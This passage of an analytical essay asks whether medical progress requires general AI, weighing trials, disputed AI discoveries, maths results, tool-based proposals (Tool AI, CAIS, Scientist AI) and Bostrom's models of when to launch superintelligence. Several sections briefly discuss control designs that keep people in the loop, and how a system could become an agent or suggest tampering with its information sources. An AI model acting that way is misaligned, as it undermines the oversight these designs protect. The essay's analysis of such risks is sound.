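*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks over several weeks. Some could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core set of tasks. Only about one person in 20 in each group did so, with no significant difference between the groups. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

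With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models may teach novices more effectively. Novices are also a poor stand-in for the trained technicians who would work with an AI biologist. But the result is evidence against the idea that a laboratory could replace experienced staff with beginners who follow an AI's instructions.

### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic set up a biology group in spring 2026 and announced a more open-ended kind of discovery that September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its model Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

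The scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such an analysis.

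Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei wrote that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes, but Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. The system is about as well understood as CRISPR was in 1987, when nobody could explain the repeats. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment 36 years later, so saving two months on the initial search would have shortened that time by less than 1%. Agents could help much more by searching for many such systems at once.

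The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already made essentially the same finding and had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's Russian summary of the dispute, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

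Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Outsiders can't check these claims without access to the training data and the agents' records.

If Anthropic is right, Claude made the finding independently, which would be impressive. But Mestre's group already had the result and would presumably have published it soon, so Claude's work brought this discovery forward very little.

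### Whether models ask new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks systems like these lack the most important part of scientific talent. In his essay *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), written partly in reply to Amodei, he says he was an excellent student, good at giving the answers his teachers expected, but then became a mediocre researcher. Great scientists, he argues, ask questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he doubted that the Sun goes round the Earth. AI developers train and test models on questions with known answers, so Wolf expects the models to be like very obedient students.

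The medical projects mostly fit his description. Peltz asked for epigenetic causes of fibrosis, Penadés supplied a question he had thought about for ten years, and OpenAI told GPT-5 what to make cheaper. The enzyme is a partial exception, because Claude noticed repeating DNA that nobody had told it to look for, and new questions often start when someone notices something odd. But the scientists had told Claude where to look and to report anything interesting, and the dispute with Mestre makes the case hard to rely on.

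Wolf's objection matters less for medicine than for physics in Copernicus's time. Much of the delay with penicillin and GLP-1 drugs came after someone had asked the right question, while researchers struggled to purify a substance or make it last longer in the body. A very good student who never doubted the textbook could have helped with both. The objection matters more for diseases like Alzheimer's, where the accepted explanation may be wrong and a system that ranks hypotheses by how well they fit the literature might keep recommending that explanation.

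### Ideas that look better than they work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested how original models' ideas are in their own field, language processing. 49 researchers and an AI system wrote proposals on the same topics, and another group of experts scored them without knowing who or what wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the researchers' 4.8. The experts thought the AI's ideas might be slightly less feasible.

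When the AI system generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Asking for more ideas soon stops producing new ones, so a million copies of one model might be much less inventive than a million different scientists.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team then gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random from the human and AI ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper on it. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

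The experts' first scores were poor predictors of later outcomes, as are many laboratory models of disease. Robin's developers designed its judge to imitate the same kind of expert opinion.

Testing a system's ideas and giving it the results seems to help. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and other colleagues built software that carries out models' ideas about training language models and reports the results. Ten rounds of search cut the time for one training task from 36 minutes to 20. But when the team trained a model directly on the results, its average idea improved while its best ideas did not, because it converged on simple, safe ones.

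Newer models have not clearly overcome the weakness in judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents had more trouble producing research that experts would accept than writing and running the code.

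### Seven hundred mathematics papers

General-purpose models have done far more original work in mathematics than in medicine, and they have improved very quickly. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

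On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

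Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this. OpenAI translated many proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

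Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the model's paper on it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If the proof is correct, the model was much better at solving the problem than at explaining the solution to another person. This is some evidence that a machine can be scientifically creative without being equally skilled socially, although the model may have had little training in exposition.

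The release also bears on Wolf's objection. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, Infobae reports.

Checking explains much of the difference between mathematics and medicine. If a share q of a system's answers are right, and each check costs c, then finding one right answer costs on average

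c/q

If each of the 372 sets of results counts as one solved problem, the success rate on the 4,000 problems was about 9%. That would be a good rate when a computer does the checking. In September the same model produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint reports that the solution took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. But if 9% of an AI's drug candidates worked, and each needed a phase 2 trial with 100 patients, finding one good drug would take about 1,100 patients.

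Drugs can be tested more cheaply on organoids or cells in a dish, but a drug that works there may do nothing for a patient. These tests are much less reliable than checking a proof in Lean, which shows that the proof is correct as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

Mathematics also needs no new facts about the world. Everything needed to settle a problem follows from its definitions and axioms, so a system can solve it by thinking for longer. Kelly's objection to thinkism therefore applies to medicine but not to mathematics. Even a model that had solved every open problem in mathematics would still need laboratories and patients to cure disease.

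## Whether medical research can be divided among tools and people

A medical laboratory already divides its work. Technicians grow cells, statisticians analyse results, and the head of the laboratory decides what to try next, so nobody has to be good at everything. AI tools could take over some of these jobs and leave the rest to people. Such a team's speed would depend largely on how much time it loses in each handover.

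### Three proposals for dividing the work

Aguirre's Tool AI includes composite systems, which *Keep the Future Human* describes as AI models and ordinary software that pass work to one another in ways people can follow. No single component would come close to AGI, but the whole system could be very general and very capable. People would make the important decisions. Any component that acted by itself would need a guaranteed limit on what it could do, stated as a justified probability of failure.

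Under Aguirre's proposal, biologists, chemists and doctors would keep their jobs and get much better tools. He concedes that curing all disease would take longer this way but doesn't estimate how much longer. The strength of his case depends heavily on whether the delay is two years or fifty.

The engineer Eric Drexler had already proposed a more thorough division of labour in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service does one bounded job. Sotala (2020) defines a service as producing bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A service can still know a great deal. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would all help a translation service, but its only job would be to turn one text into another.

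For a new drug, one service might rank targets, another design molecules and another plan the tests, while others coordinated them. If researchers needed a service that didn't exist, a development service would build it. People would set the goals and choose among strategies. Drexler thinks this would slow the work only a little, because people can guide and monitor research without approving every step. But his argument is about research on AI itself, and he grants that applications in the wider world raise different concerns. Drug research involves animals and patients, so people will want to approve more of the steps.

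Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. Google's Co-Scientist supports both judgments, because it divides research among agents with separate jobs, as Drexler proposed, but every agent is a copy of the same general-purpose model.

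The third proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part, the world model, would generate competing theories to explain the data and give each a probability. The other part, the inference machine, would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

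Research would go round in a cycle:

1. The system weighs the competing theories against the existing data.
2. It suggests experiments that should help to tell the theories apart.
3. People carry out the experiments.
4. The results join the data, and the system revises its probabilities.

The system would favour experiments according to the information it expects them to give. If T is the true theory and O is the outcome of the experiment, the expected information is

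I(T; O) = H(T) − H(T | O)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose there are two equally likely theories of why a tumour resists a drug, so H(T) is 1 bit. An experiment that comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other gives about 0.53 bits. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it gives only about 0.03 bits.

A machine can use this calculation to do much of the planning of research without controlling a laboratory. But the calculation leaves out time and money unless someone adds them. A five-year trial may give more information than a week's work on cells, and someone has to decide whether the extra information is worth the wait.

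Scientist AI would lose time in every cycle, because it keeps no memory between questions and people have to bring it the new results. Bengio and colleagues chose this design for safety. They warn that someone could turn the system into an agent, perhaps by accident, by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then carries out the answer. An engineer who took people out of the cycle to save time would also remove some of the protection.

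None of these proposals does without general intelligence altogether. In slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role of "general" in AGI. Bengio and colleagues think that specialised models might be enough for most research "for now", but their full system could be generally intelligent. They expect it to be safe because it lacks goals and has few ways to act. All three proposals are alternatives to a single autonomous agent, but they are much weaker evidence that medicine could do without general intelligence anywhere in the system.

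### What the virtual biologist adds

Amodei wants his virtual biologist "to perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". He argues that AI can truly accelerate biology only by speeding up the whole research process.

Amdahl's law supports Amodei on that last point, since any step that stays slow limits how much the whole process can speed up. But the law implies only that every slow step must get faster. A different tool could help with each one, and people could decide how the steps fit together. AlphaFold, which Amodei cites as a proof of principle, sped up one step without directing anyone's research.

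The virtual biologist also divides the work with people, who still have to feed the mice and take the blood samples unless the laboratory has robots for everything. The main difference from Tool AI is that the virtual biologist, not the scientist, gives the instructions.

Research institutes are trying intermediate arrangements. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that scientists at these institutes use Claude-based agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, work that can otherwise make projects take years. A strict division would leave coordination to people. Asimov Press' *AI for Science* describes collaboration between people and machines as the most plausible future for science.

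### Automating everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further than Amodei and think that even an AI that did all the work of researchers would not be the main source of medical progress. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which they wrote for the research institute Epoch AI when they worked there, they argue that AI will speed up medicine mainly by automating ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Both later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

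As part of their case, they estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. About half came from investment in machines, buildings and the like, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

These figures are weak evidence about medicine. A drug that gives a retired woman ten more healthy years adds almost nothing to output per hour. Researchers also had to invent penicillin and semaglutide before any factory could make them, so research can be indispensable even if it accounts for a small share of growth.

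Their other argument is based on 14 tasks from an American survey of medical scientists' work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of these, only one of which was among the five most important. Handling toxic materials safely ranked first in importance, with preparing tissue samples close behind. They conclude that an AI able to do all of a researcher's work could already do most other jobs, so automation would reach offices and shops before science was fully automated.

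If the 14 tasks took equal time and people kept the other eight, AI could speed up the work by a factor of at most 14/8, or 1.75. This figure is very rough because the survey measures how important each task is, not how many hours it takes. Some of the labels are also debatable. Epoch AI counts advising doctors and conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, but not investigating the cause of a disease. The analysis dates from when GPT-4.5 was current, and agents have since become much better at long tasks on a computer, though they still need a robot or a person to prepare a tissue sample.

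The argument about jobs is a good objection to the idea that a model could take over science by reasoning alone, but a weaker one to dividing the work between tools and people. A laboratory that uses tools doesn't need to automate every task, and it already employs people who can handle toxic materials.

Erdil and Barnett are probably right that cheaper buildings, equipment and staff would help medicine a great deal. More nurses and trial sites would shorten the wait for patients, and cheaper clinics would find more people with tuberculosis. But this progress needs AI in many jobs, and many separate systems could do those jobs. It may also be slow. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, and find that the acceleration adds only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because the tasks still done by people limit growth.

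### How general PASTA would have to be

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, described a kind of AI that falls between a set of tools and a virtual biologist. He called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), and defined it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the baggage of the term AGI, since he thought something narrower could be enough to transform the world. He left open whether PASTA would be one system or several.

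Holden Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. The word "all" brings back much of the generality he hoped to avoid. Speeding up drug development requires recruiting patients, settling disputes between departments and convincing a regulator. PASTA needs a great deal of social skill if those activities count. Otherwise, people still have to do them, and progress may fall well short of a radical speedup.

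Karnofsky defines PASTA by its result, so PASTA must be able to do any task that would otherwise hold science back. The claim that a radical speedup requires PASTA is therefore nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show which abilities are necessary. PASTA could still be worse than people at writing novels or raising children. Bensinger would add that an AI able to do all the sciences already has most of what makes a mind general.

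The term PASTA is still useful because it distinguishes the range of work done from the range any one worker can do. A collection of Drexler's services could count as PASTA even if no single service could run a project. Whether it would be as fast as a virtual biologist depends on how long it takes to pass work between the services and the people who supervise them.

### One cancer drug under both arrangements

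Suppose a company wants a pill for a type of pancreatic cancer that existing drugs barely slow. The table follows the project under both arrangements. The last column gives rough guesses at how long the work would wait for people to make decisions that a virtual biologist could make. It excludes waits for ethics committees, recruitment and regulators, which both arrangements need.

| Step | Tools and people | Virtual biologist | Wait for decisions |
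|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Tools rank proteins from tumour data, then scientists pick one and test it | It picks the target and tells the laboratory how to test it | Several months |
| Making a candidate | Tools design molecules, chemists approve and make them, then tools analyse the results for the next round | It approves its own designs, and people or robots make them | 7 months |
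| Laboratory and animal tests | Tools predict harms, then toxicologists choose doses and decide whether to continue | It plans the tests and interprets them, and people look after the animals | 2 months |
| Trials | Tools draft the plan and look for suitable patients, then doctors run the trial and managers decide what comes next | It plans and coordinates the trial, but doctors treat the patients, who must consent | 3 months |
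| Approval | Tools assemble the evidence, then staff check it and regulators decide | It assembles the evidence and answers questions, but regulators decide | Very little |

Suppose the chemists need 30 rounds of design and testing to make a candidate, and the laboratory takes 21 days to make and test each batch. Someone approves the designs before each batch, and someone reviews the results afterwards. If the team meets once a week, each decision waits about 3.5 days on average. The two waits lengthen each round to 28 days and add 210 days, or about seven months, over the 30 rounds.

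Let P be the time for the physical work in a round, h the number of handovers, and w the average wait at each one. Taking people's decisions out of the round would speed it up by a factor of

S = (P + hw)/P = 1 + hw/P

With the numbers above, S is 1.33. If robots cut the physical work to three days and the team still met once a week, S would be 3.3. The wait would be as long as before but would take up most of the round. Human attention therefore becomes the bottleneck in the laboratory once making and testing a batch takes less time than deciding what to do with it.

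The same thing happens to the project as a whole. The waits in the table after the company has chosen a target add up to about a year. Removing them from the 13.5-year timetable from Eli Lilly would make the whole path only 1.08 times as fast. If better tools and shorter trials had already cut the path to 3 years, removing the waits would make it 1.5 times as fast. Amodei imagines the whole path taking about a year, which is about as long as the waits alone.

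Tools and people could achieve most of a several-fold speedup before delays in handing work to each other mattered much. To get close to a tenfold speedup, the team would have to change how it makes decisions, for example by keeping specialists on call. If they answered within half a day, a year of waiting would shrink to less than two months. People made the important decisions about the COVID-19 vaccines, and Moderna's still went from design to emergency use in eleven months.

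Treating every drug as an emergency would be harder. Companies have about 23,000 drugs in development. If each one needed five specialists on call, developing ten times as many would require more than a million specialists. Better judgement about drug candidates would lower that number.

Human attention would probably run short first in choosing a target, because tools can produce plausible explanations much faster than experts can check them. If a model does six months of a scientist's analysis overnight but checking it takes two weeks, the scientist and model together can work at most 13 times as fast as the scientist alone. If checking takes a month, the limit is six times. In trials, the attention of doctors and patients is scarce, and a virtual biologist would have to wait for them too.

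Nobody knows the minimum amount of human attention that medical research requires. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes the same point about knowledge work in general. Published estimates of the share of work that has to stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and people may be spending far more time than the work needs.

Some handovers also save time, because people catch mistakes. A 3.5-day review before a 21-day experiment saves time if it prevents a wasted experiment more than one time in six. Before a 2.5-year phase 2 trial, the review needs to prevent a wasted trial only about one time in 260. A three-day experiment run by robots takes less time than the review, so the review is worth the delay only if the experiment is expensive or dangerous. This suggests letting machines run the quick experiments and having people review the steps where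 a mistake would waste years, much as Drexler recommends for strategic decisions.

The calculation assumes that the people reviewing the work understand it. A chemist can see that a molecule would be hard to make, but might not notice a subtle flaw in an argument that rests on 1,500 papers. If the machine's judgement became reliably better than the reviewer's, the review would only cause delay. That hasn't happened in interpreting biological data, where Kosmos was weakest.

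### Specialised skill from general training

Another argument against dividing AI into narrow tools is that developers now build the best tools by training a large model on nearly everything and then specialising it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* divides the recent history of AI into three phases. In the first, developers trained a separate system for each task. In the second, from about 2019 to 2023, they trained on broad data from the internet, and models improved at everything together. In the third, they again train deliberately for particular skills, but they start from the broad models.

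The economics are easy to see. If a general model costs G to train, adapting it to one task costs a, and building a specialised model from scratch costs c, the general route is cheaper for n tasks when

G + na < nc

The cost of the general model is spread over all the tasks, so this route looks better the more tools medicine needs. A laboratory that starts from a free model such as Google's Gemma doesn't pay that cost.

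AlphaFold is the best counterexample to the claim that medical research needs general intelligence. According to *Keep the Future Human*, training it took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. When researchers have good data and a precise question, general training can use far more computing than the task requires. General training helps more with reading tasks, such as finding a forgotten paper on debris in the eye.

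A general model can also be turned into a narrower tool. Bengio and colleagues suggest distillation, which uses a large model to train smaller, specialised ones. These would keep some of the large model's ability to generalise but contain only the relevant scientific knowledge. Aguirre expects that developers with a fixed amount of computing power might use half of it for general training and half for a narrow range of skills. The resulting model would be superhuman at a few things and close to human level at the rest, and he would accept it as a tool.

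This argument supports the claim that medicine requires general AI as a step towards building specialised tools. However, the general models it depends on already exist. Showing that AGI is a necessary step would require evidence that specialised tools stop improving unless the general models they are built on keep improving. That may be true of tools that propose explanations, but it is less likely for tools that predict how a molecule binds, where new measurements matter more.

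### Whether planning research already takes autonomy

Open-ended research is hard to specify in advance. A scientist looking for the cause of a cancer doesn't know what the fifth experiment will be, because that depends on the results of the first four. A machine that could plan such a project would have to pursue a goal through many steps and change its plan when something failed. That sounds like the autonomy that Tool AI is supposed to lack.

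Aguirre, who supports tools, admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues, who also support tools, say that asking their system for plans of action could bring back the dangers of an agent, because some plans achieve a goal in ways nobody wanted. Even a system that only designs experiments might suggest tampering with the source of the information.

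The best reply is that planning and acting can be separate jobs. Scientist AI could suggest the fifth experiment after people gave it the results of the first four, without running a laboratory. Drexler similarly divides engineering design into subtasks that don't need an agent. Robin offers some practical support because it found ripasudil without planning its own steps, although people chose the disease.

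Tool AI can also be more autonomous than the argument assumes, as long as the system isn't both general and highly capable. A robot laboratory that spent a month improving one recipe by itself would be autonomous but narrow, so it could still be a tool. When the recipe stopped improving, people would have to ask whether the laboratory was working on the right problem.

People would mainly supply persistence. Karikó pursued mRNA for years while most signs suggested that others had little interest in it. The scientist asking the questions can persist in this way even if the system answering them starts afresh each time and so cannot.

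This argument therefore supports the claim that research needs a more autonomous system to save time. Such a system would require fewer handovers, and the cancer drug example shows that this saves a large share of the time when everything else is fast. The argument doesn't show that such a system is strictly necessary, since people can supply the missing direction. Even if it succeeded completely, it would show only that research needs autonomy, and a system can be autonomous without being general.

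### What a halt on general AI might still allow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If even they would allow narrow medical systems, then the world could give up general AI and still use AI in medicine.

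Yudkowsky said something similar in a March 2023 essay for *Time*, writing that he might make an exception to his proposed ban for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. The AI must not be trained on internet text, and its training would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban. AlphaFold fits these conditions well, because it learned from protein data and can't hold a conversation.

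The exemption is much narrower than Tool AI. It would exclude Co-Scientist and Robin, which work by reading papers. It would probably also exclude C2S-Scale and GPT-4b micro, since both began as language models. Evo, which learned from DNA alone, might qualify. Researchers would keep tools that predict shapes and design molecules, but would have to read the literature and choose targets themselves.

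Yudkowsky's willingness to make an exception for some systems is evidence about which systems he considers dangerous, not about whether the exempted ones are enough for a radical speedup. Most of the handovers in the cancer project would remain, and the tools would help least with choosing a target, where judgement is already scarcest. Chemists could still work much faster than before AlphaFold on a protein whose role in disease is well understood.

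The exemption counts against the claim that general intelligence is strictly needed, but it does not bear on the other two senses of "requires". Narrow systems have already helped scientists find antibiotics that work in mice, and a halt on general AI would not prevent people from testing the next one in patients. The exemption does not show how many years patients would lose while people did the reading and planning that a broader system could have done.

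## How the answer bears on the timing of general AI

People who want general AI soon often point to the deaths it could prevent. If medicine could prevent most of those deaths without general AI, this argument for hurrying would be much weaker.

Kelsey Piper states the argument plainly in *The costs of caution*, a reply to a Twitter user who had asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses. About 150,000 people die every day, she writes, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. She argues that AI able to do everything scientists do would increase the number of top biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, so anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving. Her grandparents are in their nineties, and she thinks faster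 AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wants to go slowly, because she thinks the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe is too high.

Piper imagines AI researchers that both think of new ideas and navigate bureaucracies, so she assumes general intelligence. If specialised tools could help patients nearly as much, a moratorium on general AI would cause far fewer deaths.

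### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and considers only what is best for people alive today.

In his simplest model, the world launches superintelligence now or never. Let L0 be the average person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and L1 the figure with it. A launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, so it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × L1 is greater than L0. Rearranged, that is

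x < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years. For L1 he uses 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With these values, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%.

Medical progress from lesser tools would raise L0. The table shows how little that changes the threshold unless the progress is enormous:

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest acceptable risk |
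|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 60 | 1,400 | 96% |
| 700 | 1,400 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |

Tools would have to slow ageing itself to change the threshold much, because curing individual diseases adds few years of life. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, since people who escape cancer soon die of something else. The last row is Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be much harder to treat than he expects.

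The high threshold also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, 40 years is worth about 18 and 1,400 years about 33, and the threshold falls to 44%. Tools that halved the death rate would then lower the threshold to 28%. Bostrom adds discounting in his later models. He also adds the possibility that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, which raises the threshold again.

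### Tools that get there later

These calculations treat lesser tools as a partial success. Aguirre instead expects that people with tools would find the same cures but take longer. Bostrom doesn't work out this case, but it can be calculated from his assumptions.

Suppose tools would bring the same 1,400 years of life without any risk of catastrophe, but D years later than superintelligence. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy only if

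x < (1 − e^(−D/L0)) × (1 − L0/L1)

The first factor is the share of people who would die during the extra wait, if the death rate stayed constant.

| Extra years the tools would take | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 50 | 69% |

So whether tools could eventually do everything superintelligence could, and how much later, matters much more than how many diseases they could cure in the next few years. If tools would take only two years longer, even a 6% risk of killing everyone is too high for people who care only about their own survival, but if the delay is fifty years, they should accept a risk that most people would find appalling.

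### How long to wait

The world could also launch superintelligence later, once researchers have made it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate m0 before launch and at a much lower rate m1 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a continuous rate r. Without discounting, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

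or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when those two effects balance.

Unlike the now-or-never threshold, this balance depends heavily on the death rate before launch. The table applies both formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

| Death rate before launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
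|---|---|---|
| As in Bostrom's model | 97% | 9 years |
| Halved | 94% | 15 years |
| Cut by 90% | 71% | 32 years |

Halving the death rate barely changes whether to launch superintelligence at all, but it lengthens the best delay before launch by about six years. Partial success in curing illness with tools short of superintelligence could therefore weaken the case for hurrying, even if it left the case for eventually building superintelligence almost unchanged.

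Bostrom gives a similar example himself. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. If deaths fell in proportion, a 50-year wait would cost as much as 5 years at the present death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it:

5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years

At the death rate in his model, about 21% of people alive today would die during those 50 years instead of 71%. He thinks waiting that long might then make sense, since safety researchers could use the time to make the risk minimal.

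Good evidence from trials would be a reason to wait longer even before the treatment was available, because people's life expectancy without superintelligence rises as soon as they can foresee the fall in mortality. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, but he thinks it more plausible if AGI is several decades away. He says it could come from weaker AI, specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment, or medical research without AI.

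### Discounting and the length of a pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Safety research progresses quickly at first because researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. He also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

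He then asks what would happen if the death rate before launch dropped all the way to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an AGI that is available immediately include these:

| Risk if launched at once | Best pause at the model's normal death rate, 3% discounting | With the very low death rate, 3% discounting | With the very low death rate, 1.5% discounting |
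|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom considers the change at 3% fairly limited, partly because most of the safety gains come early in the pause. That fits the top two rows, but at a starting risk of 50% the best pause becomes nearly five times as long.

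Discounting is the other reason that near-perfect health doesn't lengthen the pause more. In the model, people are impatient because they may die before the launch and because they care less about later benefits. At the normal death rate, the risk of dying contributes 2.5% a year and discounting 3%, for a total of 5.5%. If deaths almost stop, about 3.1% remains, nearly all of it from discounting. With a 1.5% discount rate, the same medical success would cut the total from 4% to about 1.6%.

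Much of the disagreement is therefore about which discount rate to use. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. Someone who would happily swap a healthy year at 40 for one at 63 should use a lower rate and be willing to wait longer for safety once medicine had removed most of the danger of waiting.

If AGI is 20 years away, the recommended pauses are much shorter, because safety researchers will have reduced the risk by the time it arrives. If safety progress is slow before then, and the risk would be 50% if AGI arrived today, the recommended pause is 11 months at the normal death rate and 1.3 years at the very low one.

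### The same trials for everyone

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut deaths quickly. Many new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people worldwide. If the death rate changes much around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise, for instance because AI makes new biological weapons easier to produce.

Yet his formulas include no such delay for superintelligence. In them, the death rate drops at launch, although doctors would have to test a superintelligence's cures in people too.

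Adding a seven-year delay between the launch of superintelligence and the cures barely changes the best wait in the basic timing model, about 9.4 years, because postponing the launch by a year still postpones the cures by a year. The delay does change how much good less capable tools can do in the meantime.

Suppose new treatments take seven years to reach patients, whether they come from tools or from superintelligence, and today's tools could find treatments that halve the death rate. Cures from superintelligence would arrive in year 7 if it were launched now, or in year 12 if the world waited five years. The extra deaths from waiting would therefore occur between years 7 and 12, when the treatments found with tools would already be in use. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, those treatments would cut the share of people alive in year 7 who die by year 12 from 12% to about 6%. Trials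 would delay the benefits of the tools and the harm from waiting by the same amount.

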